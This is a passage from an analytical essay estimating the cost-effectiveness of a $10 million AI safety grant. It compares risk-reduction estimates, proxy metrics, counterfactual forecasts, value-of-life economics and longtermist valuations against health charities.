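The programme would also lower the risk only indirectly. Its researchers have to discover something useful about AI systems that may not exist yet, companies have to adopt it, and it then has to prevent a catastrophe. The work adds nothing if somebody else would have found the same thing in time. Suppose the donor gives a 10% chance to a useful discovery, 20% to its adoption, 25% to nobody else finding it in time, and 0.1% to its then preventing a catastrophe. The product is five in a million, or 0.05 basis points, the same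 as one ten-thousandth of a 5% risk. The donor may have some idea how often research succeeds and how often companies adopt it. Nobody has any idea how likely an adopted discovery is to prevent a catastrophe, and 1% or 0.01% would be as easy to defend as 0.1%.

Dividing credit among funders is also difficult. If a result needed all three of the grants it received, each funder can truthfully claim the whole result depended on its money, and the claims add up to 300%. Game theorists divide credit fairly using the Shapley value, which averages what each contributor adds over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Calculating it would require knowing the outcomes of even more alternative scenarios than a trial would. NunoSempere's rough substitute is to shrink an estimate in proportion to the number of people or steps that success requires.

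A fellowship could run a partial experiment by comparing the later careers of applicants just above and just below its admission cutoff. This would measure the fellowship's effect on careers but not on extinction risk, and few organisations in the field have tried anything similar. NunoSempere fully recommends only two of the ten strategies: estimating intermediate outputs, such as research papers, and checking a project against a threshold that would settle the decision. He gives a "maybe" to estimating the risk reduction directly, though he has published such an estimate himself.

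### Dividing a field's effect by its cost

NunoSempere finds the effect of a single researcher too small to picture, so he starts with the whole AI safety field, which he assumes has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%. He estimates that the field has 300 to 10,000 people, who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 per year and have worked in it for an average of three to seven years. Dividing the total cost by the risk reduction gives $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. At those prices, the example grant would reduce the risk by 0.008 to 5.6 basis points.

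Outsiders can check the size of the AI safety field. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* lists organisations one by one and counts about 1,100 full-time workers, 600 of them technical, up from 400 in 2022. Readers objected that it misses people who do safety work elsewhere, particularly in universities, but such errors are modest. Estimates of the reduction in risk can't be checked against a list. In a footnote, NunoSempere sets the lower limit at 0.01% because the reduction is not completely insignificant, and reasons that it is definitely lower than 5%, so 2% seemed a reasonable upper limit.

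The result depends heavily on the guess about how much the researchers have reduced the risk. Employing 1,100 people at $100,000 a year for five years costs $550 million. If they have reduced the risk by 2%, each basis point of reduction costs $2.75 million, and the example grant buys 3.6 basis points. If they have reduced it by 0.01%, a basis point costs $550 million, and the same grant buys 0.018.

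Other estimates of this type follow the same pattern. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research*, posted in April 2026, puts the years of life saved per researcher at 830 under its low assumptions and 5 million under its middle ones, about 6,000 times as many. The size of the field accounts for a factor of 4 and the number of life-years at stake for a factor of 6. The remaining factor of 250 comes from the assumed effect of the whole field, which is a 1% chance of cutting the risk by 1% in the low case and a 50% chance of cutting it by 5% in the middle case.

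A donor who takes the baseline risk from one source and the risk reduction from another should also check that they are consistent. NunoSempere puts total existential risk at 7% to 30%, which leaves room for a reduction of two percentage points. But if the risk of extinction from AI is 0.38%, as the superforecasters estimate, safety researchers can't already have removed two percentage points unless the risk was once about six times as high. With a 0.38% baseline, a $10 million grant that lowers the risk by 5.6 basis points would remove 15% of the remaining risk.

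*What is the expected value of working on AI safety?*, a career calculator that a university student published in 2026, avoids this contradiction by treating the effect as a share of the risk. It assumes that every doubling of total research effort removes 5% of whatever risk there is. In symbols, if the field's effort grows from N to N + x researcher-years,

share of risk removed ≈ 5% × log₂((N + x) / N).

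The calculator sets the field's total at about 15,000 researcher-years. At $100,000 each, the example grant pays for another 100 researcher-years, which is about one hundredth of a doubling and so removes about 0.05% of the risk. That is 0.24 basis points if the baseline risk is 5%, and 0.018 if it is 0.38%. The student then counts only 30% of a new researcher's effect, because somebody else might have done the same work. This would reduce the grant's effect to 0.07 or 0.005 basis points.

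The logarithm is an improvement because it makes each extra researcher worth less than the one before. The 5% is no better founded than NunoSempere's 2%. It comes from a forum comment suggesting 5% to 10%, and the student writes that nobody has measured it. After a member of a forecasting group pointed out that the calculator understated the group's probability of catastrophe by a factor of 33, the student withdrew support for the post except as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

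Simple division ignores diminishing returns. A commenter on *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* objected that 500 researchers probably have much more than half the chance of averting disaster that 1,000 would have, so the next researcher adds less than the average one. This matters more now that funding is growing so fast. According to the *AI safety funder bulletin*, the funder Macroscopic is more than tripling its giving in 2026, and Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, appears to have tripled its own. Having more funders also makes it more likely that someone else would have paid for a good project anyway. But if a few exceptional people produce most of the value, a programme that reliably finds them could beat the average. NunoSempere thinks this may be true of MATS, which trains new safety researchers under experienced mentors.

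A grant's expected reduction in risk is its size multiplied by the average reduction per dollar. In NunoSempere's model, that average is 0.136 basis points per million dollars, which gives 1.4 basis points for the example grant of $10 million. Dividing the grant by the average cost per basis point would suggest a reduction of only 0.0001 basis points, more than 10,000 times smaller, under the same assumptions. The average cost is about $94 billion per basis point, although the median is only $27 million, because a few of the model's draws combine high costs with almost no effect.

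A unit error can distort an estimate almost as much. In 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a model for comparing charitable causes. NunoSempere cites the organisation's illustration of a project that costs $8 billion to $20 billion and cuts existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, or higher if the 0.6% is a share of the risk rather than an absolute change.

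NunoSempere uses his range as one of three thresholds, which require less precision than an estimate. The most ambitious, for funders already committed to the field, is his $5.4 million per basis point, which the example grant would meet by removing 1.9 basis points. The middle threshold is the price of technical safety research. If a project can't match that price, its money should go to technical safety research instead. At the model's median, the example grant would have to remove 0.37 basis points to match it.

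He sets the weakest threshold by imagining the largest effort humanity could make, in which 10 million to 100 million people work for 5 to 50 years to reduce the risk of a catastrophe from 100% to zero. This would cost about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive as grossly inefficient. The example grant passes if it removes at least 0.0033 basis points. This is a low bar, but a donor still needs some estimate of the grant's effect to know whether it passes.

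Even the bottom of NunoSempere's range, 0.008 basis points, exceeds the 0.0024 basis points at which the example grant would save as many present lives as the health charities. But that low estimate depends on his decision at the start to rule out a total effect from the whole field below 0.01%. A sceptic who thinks the field has achieved only 0.001% would get 0.0008 basis points, and would give the money to the health charities.

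### Counting research years and viewer-minutes

Grantmakers who distrust such guesses can measure a proxy, an observable result that stands in for the reduction in risk. The most elaborate attempt is a set of models built in 2023 for the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit that wanted to compare ways of drawing people into the field. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* describes the model for student programs, which measures benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One of these is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity. The work must be on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop specially designed inputs from fooling AI systems.

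Everything else converts into that unit through weights. A professor counts as ten scientists and an engineer as a tenth of one. For each participant,

research years = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫₀⁶⁰ (labour × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt,

where t is years from now. The modellers run this once with the programme and once without it, and the difference is the benefit. In their simplest example, $200,000 supports ten undergraduates, each with a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist. A student who does so works on safety from year 2 to year 60, and without the programme would have worked on something irrelevant to it. That gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 research years per student, 11.6 for the group, and 58 per $1 million.

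The modellers then add realism in stages. The table gives research years per $1 million after each one.

| Programme | Actual costs and numbers | Adding career prospects | Adding ability and topic | Adding productivity, dropping out and time discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high-school students | 15 | 39 | 340 | 4.7 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | 190 | 270 | 1,000 | 19 |
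| Student group at a top university | 520 | 470 | 2,800 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | 560 | 2,600 | 18,000 | 340 |

The figure for stipends rises to 18,000 and then falls by a factor of about 50, mostly because the modellers value research 20% less for each year it lies in the future. At that rate, work eight years away counts for about a sixth as much as work done today. The four programmes stay in the same order throughout. A grantmaker who only has to choose between student programmes could learn something from that order, although the student group would come first at a very high discount rate and joint last at a very low one. A donor deciding whether to fund AI safety at all needs the absolute figure, which keeps changing.

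The "research year" is a less solid measure than its name suggests. CAIS compares the programmes with paying a talented scientist $500,000 to work for one year on trojans, hidden triggers that make an AI system misbehave. It counts that year as 84 research years because it rates the scientist at ten times average ability and the topic at ten times the relevance of adversarial robustness. The modellers say they took most of their inputs second-hand "following a short moment of thought" and adjusted them afterwards. They also count only technical research, so a programme that sent its best students into government would get no credit for them.

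CAIS meant the models to support its decisions, not determine them. By the time this model was published, CAIS had already replaced the summer course with one it expected to be more cost-effective. The 2026 career calculator uses the same unit, or a very similar one, and estimates that a new graduate will contribute 1.7 quality-adjusted researcher-years before advanced AI arrives.

At the rate for the trojans scientist, the example grant would buy about 1,700 research years. Converting those into basis points requires an estimate of how much risk one research year removes. The obvious way to get one is to guess how much the whole field has reduced the risk and divide by its total research years. Counting research years helps to compare projects of one kind, but converting them into risk reduction still requires the guess that NunoSempere made at the outset.

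Videos have the advantage that anyone can count the views. In 2025 Abramovitch, in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, ranked video makers for Manifund, a platform on which donors fund projects in public. He used this formula and divided the result by what each channel had cost:

quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × Qa × Qf × Qm.

Qa is the quality of the audience, where an average human scores 1 and most audiences fall between 0.1 and 100. Qf is the fidelity of the message in a minute of the video, relative to a minute of an average video by Robert Miles, an early explainer of AI safety. It is normally between 0.01 and 10. Qm is how closely the message matches what the evaluator wants people to hear, on a scale from −1 to 1. Good channels came out at 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Advertising an existing video on YouTube buys about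 8 unadjusted minutes per dollar, and paying people the average world wage to watch would buy 10.

Because the usual ranges for audience and fidelity each span a factor of 1,000, an evaluator's opinions can easily outweigh the viewing figures. The figures were also unreliable. One of the ranked creators replied that Abramovitch had understated the watch time of his short clips by a factor of ten and counted his costs as $24,000 instead of $8,000. He calculated that correcting the data raised his score from 18 to 389, moving him from far below the good channels to above them. He also pointed out that the 17 million views credited to one podcast were for its publisher's whole channel, and that the podcast had about 1 million.

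The same creator then questioned the unit of measurement in *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos*. A video by a little-known channel, Siliconversations, spent its whole length urging viewers to write to their representatives. It led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one email for every 40 views. He believes a polished film with 1.4 million views led to many fewer. He would replace minutes watched with the number of successful appeals to act per view. His own videos are in the ranking, so he has an interest in how it works, but the comparison still raises doubts about ranking videos by watch time.

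Abramovitch had already argued that hardly anyone acts because of a one-minute clip, and that longer videos are more likely to change what people do. In saying so, Abramovitch concedes that minutes watched matter only as a sign of something else. Emails to legislators are a closer proxy, but they lower the risk only if a legislator reads them, a law passes, and the law makes AI safer. Counting emails also misses slower effects. Several people told Abramovitch that they work in AI safety partly because of Miles's videos, and an email count taken the week after each video would have missed that.

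### Forecasting with and without the money

Research years and viewer-minutes describe what a project produces, but a donor also wants to know how much of it would have happened anyway. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts, tried to estimate this directly in *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants*, which covers 18 AI safety proposals that were seeking money at the end of July 2026. For $57, the company's forecasting system made 54 forecasts, estimating each proposal's chance of achieving a stated result by the end of 2028 if the donor gave nothing, part of the request, or all of it.

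The wording of the question affects the forecast. A forecaster asked how likely a project is to succeed if it gets full funding may give a high number because full funding suggests that the project impressed people. FutureSearch instead asks what the donor's decision would cause. Its forecast for the case where the donor gives nothing allows for other funders stepping in, so the difference between that forecast and the one where the donor gives estimates the counterfactual effect.

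| Project and result by the end of 2028 | Request | Chance with no gift | Chance with full gift | Gain per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI: 250 parliamentarians from outside the US publicly back its statements | $1 million | 39% | 70% | 31 points |
| GPAI Policy Lab: an outside body uses or cites its methods for proving how a model was trained | $2.47 million | 11% | 27% | 6.5 points |
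| AI Safety Camp: recognised safety organisations adopt two of its outputs | $50,000 | 16% | 26% | 200 points |

FutureSearch lists the proposals by total gain, which puts ControlAI first. The last column divides the gain by the money requested, and AI Safety Camp, one of the smallest requests, has by far the highest figure. FutureSearch warns that its order does not rank the proposals by merit, because the results differ in importance.

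The estimated gain also depends on the target chosen. FutureSearch estimated that ControlAI already had 120 to 130 qualifying supporters and that $250,000 would bring in 25 to 45 more than it would otherwise gain. If the target were 130, ControlAI would almost certainly reach it with or without the donation, so the extra supporters would appear to be worth nothing.

Some of the most useful material is in the written reasons. FutureSearch's *AI safety grant donor forecasts* records that Apart Research, which turns short research sprints into papers, said in an old appeal that its funding was about to expire. The forecasting system found the group still running with about four staff. A donation would therefore help the group grow rather than save it from closure, so its counterfactual effect would be smaller than the appeal implied.

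As a check, FutureSearch gave three of the proposals to a general-purpose AI agent. The agent put ControlAI's chance without the gift at 55%, compared with FutureSearch's 39%, because it accepted the group's own count of its supporters. It put GPAI Policy Lab's at 28%, compared with 11%, after finding favourable evidence that FutureSearch's system had missed, including that the lab's head sits on an expert panel advising the EU on its AI law. That 17-point difference is larger than the 16 points that $2.47 million was forecast to add. The forecast gain might still be about right if the error shifts all the forecasts for the lab equally, but the donor can't know whether it does.

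FutureSearch says that its system beats other AI agents on thousands of questions, and it has a commercial reason to say so. The results will be known at the end of 2028, but they will test only half of each estimate, because ControlAI will either have received the $1 million or not, and nobody will see what would have happened otherwise. If a funder picked at random among proposals it thought equally good, many such forecasts taken together could show whether the predicted gains were real.

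Of all these methods, this one comes closest to measuring what a donor's money changes, but it estimates the chance of getting signatures rather than the effect on risk. A parliamentarian's signature may lead to a good law, a bad law or nothing, so we don't know by how many basis points a 31-percentage-point higher chance of getting 250 signatures changes the risk.

### Work that raises the risk

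All these estimates are misleading if safety work sometimes makes a catastrophe more likely. *When is AI safety research harmful?* describes how this could happen. Research that gets AI systems to do what people want also makes them more useful, so companies deploy them sooner and more widely. If safety is very hard, a system that looks safe enough to deploy may not be. The danger is smaller if failures grow gradually, because people can then learn from the early ones. More oddly, an AI whose goals nearly match human values could produce a worse outcome than an AI whose goals miss them completely.

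NunoSempere worries that people concerned with safety may encourage others to build AI by insisting that it will be powerful. He notes that the rationality community, an online movement that took up AI risk early, helped create DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and that their success attracted imitators. A donor could respond by funding only work with little obvious potential for harm, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, though even that may lead others to think AI is worth building. The donor could instead accept some chance of doing harm, or argue that after so much publicity a little more attention makes no difference. NunoSempere's own price per basis point leaves out this harm because he considers technical research relatively harmless.

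One reader of the career calculator said the same omission was the calculator's biggest gap, and argued that much past safety research had done harm by making AI easier to sell. The student suggested correcting for this by assuming a 90% chance that each doubling of research cuts the risk by 10% and a 10% chance that it raises the risk by 10%. That lowers the expected benefit by only a fifth. The reader replied that nobody should start a career in AI safety without an explanation of why past work did harm and a plan to avoid doing the same, and that this mattered more than adjusting the inputs.

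Rethink Priorities' model includes the possibility that an AI safety project does harm. It is a Monte Carlo simulation, which runs many times with inputs drawn at random from stated ranges. In most runs the project achieves nothing, in some it prevents extinction, and in a few it causes an extinction that would not otherwise have happened. When users let the model include a very long future, even 150,000 runs were too few to settle whether the average was positive or negative, because the answer depended on which rare and enormous results turned up in each batch. It became stable only after billions of runs.

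A stable average would still depend on the chance of harm the modeller entered. The student's 10% was a suggestion in a comment thread. Another reader of the calculator quoted Rethink Priorities' default for a small AI project, which is a 70% chance that the project's effect is good if it has one. According to the April 2026 life-years estimate, some researchers are probably doing net harm, but "everyone seems to disagree on whose work exactly".

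For the example grant, the size of the possible harm matters as much as its probability. Suppose the programme has a 70% chance of lowering the risk by 0.05 basis points and a 30% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.02 basis points, which still saves more present lives than the health charities. If the harm is twice the benefit, the expected reduction falls to 0.005 basis points. At about 2.2 times the benefit, the health charities become the better choice, and beyond 2.3 times the programme does more harm than good in expectation. A programme that publishes methods for making AI agents more reliable carries a much greater risk of harm than one that tests finished models for dangerous abilities, so the donor will learn more by reading the research plan than by applying the same percentage to every project.

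## Valuing survival by the lives of people now alive

Converting a risk reduction from basis points into money requires putting a value on human survival. The least controversial way to do this is to count only people who are already alive. Governments routinely value reductions in smaller risks this way, and some economists and philosophers have extended the method to extinction.

### The value of a statistical life

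The value of a statistical life is the sum a government will spend on small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. Suppose employers have to pay lumberjacks an extra $1,000 a year to do work that kills one in 1,000 of them. If most people would give up $1,000 to avoid that risk, 1,000 people would together give up $1 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life is $1 million. This doesn't mean anyone would agree to die for $1 million.

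US agencies value a statistical life at about $10 million. Shulman and Thornley explain that these agencies rely mainly on the extra pay in dangerous jobs, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The blog post *The myth of wage compensation for hazardous work rears its ugly head* (2026) disputes the wage evidence, and rejects the lumberjack example it quotes from a New York Times article. The blogger, persuaded by the economist Peter Dorman, sees no evidence that workers demand higher pay before they accept dangerous work.

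### From one life to a national budget

At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each American. That is more than a year's GDP per person, which Jones puts at about $85,000, but it buys protection for the 40 or so years the average person has left. He cites the Covid-19 pandemic as a precedent. The United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doubts that anyone worked out whether 4% was the right amount.

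His model has a typical person divide income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction. This person should keep spending on safety until another dollar would do equal good either way. That gives

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × V,

where s is the share of income that goes to safety and δ is the risk of extinction. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. V is the value of the person's remaining life, measured in years of average consumption. Americans consume about $56,000 each per year, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption.

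Jones finds it plausible that 1% more spending would lower the risk by at least 0.01%, and he takes 1% as a reasonable benchmark for the risk. The right-hand side is then 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%. For small shares, s / (1 − s) is close to s, so he concludes that spending at least 1.8% of GDP could be worthwhile.

The full model needs more assumptions, because the elasticity changes as spending grows. Jones gives each input a baseline value and a range.

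| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of extinction with no spending | 1% | 0% to 2% |
| Share of that risk that money could ever remove | 50% | 0% to 100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's entire GDP would remove | 50% | 0% to 99% |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5 to 20 |

With the baseline values, the best policy in the model is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The best share would fall to 5.9% if spending could remove only a fifth of the risk. It would rise to 29.5% if people also cared about one future generation as large as the present one.

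Jones then ran 10 million simulations, drawing each input at random from its range with every value equally likely. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%. When Gilson interviewed him, 1% of GDP was more than $310 billion a year.

These percentages depend on the ranges Jones chose. Nobody has measured how much of the risk money could remove, or how quickly. When he raised the upper limit on the risk from 2% to 10%, the average share rose to 20.7%. The 65.1% is therefore the proportion of combinations within his ranges that favour spending at least 1% of GDP, not the probability that the United States ought to do so.

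Jones also gives a condition for spending nothing, which is approximately

ξ × T × WTP < 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove, and T is the number of years until the danger arrives. WTP is the most that people would pay, in years of GDP, to remove all the removable risk. At baseline it is 0.6, because Jones reduces the value of life from 180 to about 120 years of consumption to allow for the ten-year wait. The product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so spending is worthwhile. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3, and the best policy would be to spend nothing.

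### A problem with the totals

Jones's baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Spending 15.8% of $85,000 every year for ten years costs each person about $134,000, but it reduces their risk of death by 0.33 percentage points, which is worth $33,000 at $10 million per life.

The mismatch seems to arise because Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption but income and spending in ten-year periods. This makes the benefit ten times too large relative to the cost. If both are in years, T drops out of his condition for spending nothing, and the baseline product becomes 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The best policy at baseline is then to spend nothing, and the share of simulations with that result would be well above a third. The result of the rough calculation also falls, from 1.8% of GDP a year to 0.18% a year for ten years. That is still about $56 billion a year, compared with the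 $1 billion that the largest philanthropic funder expects to give in 2026.

The corrected rough calculation supports a large budget and the corrected baseline supports none, although both use the same value of life and the same 1% risk. They differ in how much risk the first dollars remove. Reducing the risk by one basis point would save 33,000 expected lives among 330 million Americans, worth $330 billion. In Jones's baseline, the first 1% of GDP removes only about a third of a basis point, at a cost of roughly $900 billion per basis point. NunoSempere's estimates for the existing AI safety field ran from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point. If even the highest of those costs held for the next few billion dollars, the benefits would far exceed the spending.

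Jones may therefore be correct in telling Gilson that the right amount is far more than anyone spends now. But that would require safety work to be much more effective than he assumes in his baseline, and his model contains no evidence on whether it is.

### The ordinary cost-benefit case

Shulman and Thornley ask whether the US government should fund a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to biological defences, such as prototype vaccines and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater. Up to $10 billion might go to AI safety and governance.

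Shulman and Thornley claim that the package would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five-ninths of humanity, so each American's risk of death would fall by about 0.055 percentage points. Across the US population, that saves 181,500 lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. They then assume that the government pays everything at the start and gets the whole benefit ten years later. Discounted at 7% a year, the highest rate in federal guidance, the benefit is $646 billion, still well above the cost.

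This calculation doesn't count the value of future generations. About 80% of the life-years saved would belong to Americans alive today, and their share alone is worth about $517 billion. With the inputs Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, including a risk reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost. Even with the cautious inputs, the package's benefits exceed its cost at any value of life above about $4.3 million, so doubts about the wage evidence don't overturn the result.

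The weak point is the estimate that the package would reduce the risk of catastrophe this decade by 0.1 percentage points. To defend it, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine an enormous set of worlds that fit our present evidence, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in 1,000 of them. They call this a low bar. If the true figure were one in 2,000, the benefit would be $323 billion and the package would fail a cost-benefit test on the cautious inputs.

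The case for the pandemic measures doesn't depend on this guess. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the annual chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the measures should cost. AI risk has no comparable historical record, but AI work makes up a small part of the total cost. On the cautious inputs, reducing risk by one basis point is worth about $65 billion, so $10 billion of AI work pays for itself if it reduces risk by 0.15 basis points.

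### What the example grant costs per life

The donor can count lives, including those outside the United States, instead of using the value of a statistical life. The table applies several estimates of the grant's effect to the 8.2 billion people now alive. Most of these estimates come from the attempts to measure a project's effect on the risk.

| Source of the estimate | Basis points removed | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
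|---|---|---|---|
| NunoSempere's most favourable inputs | 5.6 | 4.6 million | $2 |
| Chain of guesses about discovery and adoption | 0.05 | 41,000 | $240 |
| NunoSempere's least favourable inputs | 0.008 | 6,600 | $1,500 |
| Break-even with the health charities | 0.0024 | 2,000 | $5,000 |
| A sceptic who thinks the whole field has removed 0.001% | 0.0008 | 660 | $15,000 |
| First dollars in Jones's baseline | 0.00001 | 9 | $1.1 million |

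The cost per life varies by a factor of about 500,000, entirely because of the estimated risk reduction, since the number of lives at stake is the same in every row. To reject the grant on these terms, a donor has to believe, as the sceptic does, that the research reduces the risk by less than 0.0024 basis points. Objecting to astronomical numbers of future people isn't enough, because the calculation counts only people now alive.

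### Stretching a price for small risks

One objection is that agencies derive the value of a statistical life from tiny risks, often around 1 in 10,000, and that people cannot pay at the same rate to reduce larger ones. Hammitt (2020), in *Valuing mortality risk in the time of COVID-19*, calculated how quickly the rate should fall for someone with $60,000 and a 1% risk of dying this year. This person would pay $992 to lower the risk by 1 in 10,000, which is equivalent to $9.9 million per life, and $48,600 to remove the whole 1%, or $4.9 million per life.

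Hammitt finds the second payment implausible, since a household with a similar income already spends about $54,000 a year on housing, food and everything else. People may be willing to spend only a certain share of their income on safety. He also considers the possibility that the figure is right and people would give up nearly everything to survive. A high starting risk raises the value, because money is of little use to someone who will probably be dead. If the chance of surviving the year were only 50%, the same person would pay almost twice as much for the 1 in 10,000 reduction.

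This objection matters for spending on the scale that Jones considers, where people give up a large part of their income. It matters much less for Shulman and Thornley's package, which lowers each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800. On Hammitt's main figures, a reduction of that size lowers the value per life by less than 8%, and Shulman and Thornley had already used $7 million instead of $10 million. The objection hardly matters for the example grant, because a reduction of 0.05 basis points is only 1 in 200,000 for each person and the comparison with the health charities doesn't use a price for a life.

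Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that his method, which adds up individual risks, treats a 10% chance of human extinction as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Many people think the risk of extinction is worse. If they are right, counting only present lives undervalues the grant, mostly because it leaves out the people who would never be born.

### Cheaper ways to save lives

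The US government values saving a life at $10 million, which is 2,000 times what the health charities need to save one. A project can therefore pass the government's test and still be a poor choice for a donor. Shulman and Thornley's package would save at least 5 million lives worldwide in expectation, at up to $80,000 each. Even with their preferred estimate of the risk reduction, 0.5 percentage points, the cost could be $16,000 per life, about three times what the charities need.

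A government could reply that it spends its citizens' money on its citizens' safety. If it rejects the package, the money is much more likely to go to road safety or pollution control than to bed nets in Africa, and Shulman and Thornley argue that the package saves American lives more cheaply than many such programmes. The charities also couldn't spend $400 billion at close to $5,000 per life saved, because that would mean saving 80 million people, more than die worldwide each year.

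Neither reply applies to a private donor with $10 million, because the charities could easily absorb that amount. The break-even point therefore still matters for this donor. Counting years of life instead of lives would raise it, because the charities mostly save young children, while the average person alive has about 40 years left. If each child gains 60 years, the break-even point rises from 0.0024 to about 0.0037 basis points, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about what the research achieves.

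### What slowing AI would cost

So far the calculation has counted only the benefit of lower risk. If safety work also delays AI, people now alive may lose medical advances and higher incomes. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks how large a one-time risk of extinction would be worth taking for AI that raises economic growth from 2% to 10% a year.

The acceptable risk depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If it loses value slowly, as in one common formula, a risk of up to about 35% is acceptable. If it loses value faster, which Jones considers more realistic, the limit is 4.9%. Consumption can then improve a life only up to a ceiling, so even infinite wealth would raise the limit only to 7.1%. But if AI also halved the death rate, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, the limit would rise from 4.9% to 29%.

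The simplest version of the model is even more sensitive to its assumptions. If the value of extra consumption declines slowly as people get richer and the annual extinction risk is 1%, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one in three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in consumption. If the risk is 2% a year, it should switch the AI off immediately. Jones says he "completely made up" both risks, which he means only as illustrations.

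*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reaches a more cautious conclusion. In its model, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to build AI that could replace all human labour if the extinction risk cannot be eliminated. That changes if the value of consumption has no upper limit, but even then the planner would pay a great deal to lower the risk.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, presses the case for speed furthest. Without superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, he gives the average person another 40 years. If it succeeded and kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it at once would then raise life expectancy as long as the chance x that it kills everyone satisfies

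(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any x below about 97%. Bostrom doesn't conclude that the world should accept a 97% risk. When he adds the possibility that waiting makes AI safer, some delay is often best, though usually of less than ten years.

About 170,000 people die every day. If superintelligence would prevent those deaths as soon as it arrived, a programme that removed 0.05 basis points of risk but delayed superintelligence by more than six hours would lose more lives than it saved. Because such a short delay could outweigh the benefit, a donor who looked only at the risk could badly misjudge the programme.

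The calculation assumes a great deal, however. New treatments would take time to reach people, and nobody knows whether AI could stop ageing. If it could, people now alive would also lose far more than 40 years each to extinction, so lowering the risk without a delay would be worth more than the table suggests. Safety research need not cause a delay. If developers are waiting until their systems are safe, better research lets them proceed sooner. Jones notes that his earlier model leaves out investment in safety. His 2025 paper assumes that people will build AI and asks only how much to spend on making it safer.

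The objection is much stronger against a campaign to pause AI, whose purpose is delay. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma’*, extended Jones's model to a six-month pause that lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. In most of the cases he tried, the pause did more harm than good because it delayed the growth. A donor considering such a campaign would need to estimate how long it would delay AI and how much it would lower the risk.

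## Valuing survival when future generations count

Extinction would also prevent the birth of everyone who would have lived later. Bostrom's estimate of at least 10^16 future lives is about a million times the number of people now alive. This is why he calculates such a high value for reducing existential risk by even one millionth of a percentage point.

On some moral views, it is no loss if a happy person never exists, and a donor who holds such a view needs only the estimates for people now alive. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) grants for the sake of argument that future lives count in full, but he objects to the arithmetic. His corrections shrink some estimates by a factor of thousands.

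### How many people might live

Bostrom's figure of 10^16 lives assumes that humanity stays on Earth. His largest figure, at least 10^52 lives of ordinary length, also counts space settlement and software minds. He writes that even if this figure has only a 1% chance of being correct, lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Grilo (2024) points out in *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?* that the multiplication gives 10^21 times as much, ten billion times more than Bostrom stated. The error doesn't affect the conclusion, because either number would outweigh anything else a donor could do.

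In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill try to show that the argument works with much smaller numbers. Their main estimate of the expected number of future people is 10^24. Their low estimate is 10^18, which can be reached by assigning a one-in-a-billion chance to humanity filling the solar system. Their "restricted" estimate of 10^14 assumes ten billion lives per century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a mammal species, with no space settlement and no digital minds.

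For AI, Greaves and MacAskill assume at least a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, or 0.001 percentage points. On the restricted estimate, each $100 then saves 100 lives in expectation, compared with 0.025 for bed nets, 0.02 for pandemic preparation and 0.00003 for looking for asteroids. Of the three ways to reduce catastrophic risk, only work on AI beats bed nets without a larger estimate of future lives, and they concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for its effect.

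At their rate, the example grant removes 0.001 basis points of risk. That would save 820 people now alive, fewer than the 2,000 that the health charities would save. If 10^14 future people also count, the same grant saves 10 million lives, at $1 each. The donor's decision can therefore depend on whether future people count, even when everyone agrees on what the research achieves.

### A constant risk in every century

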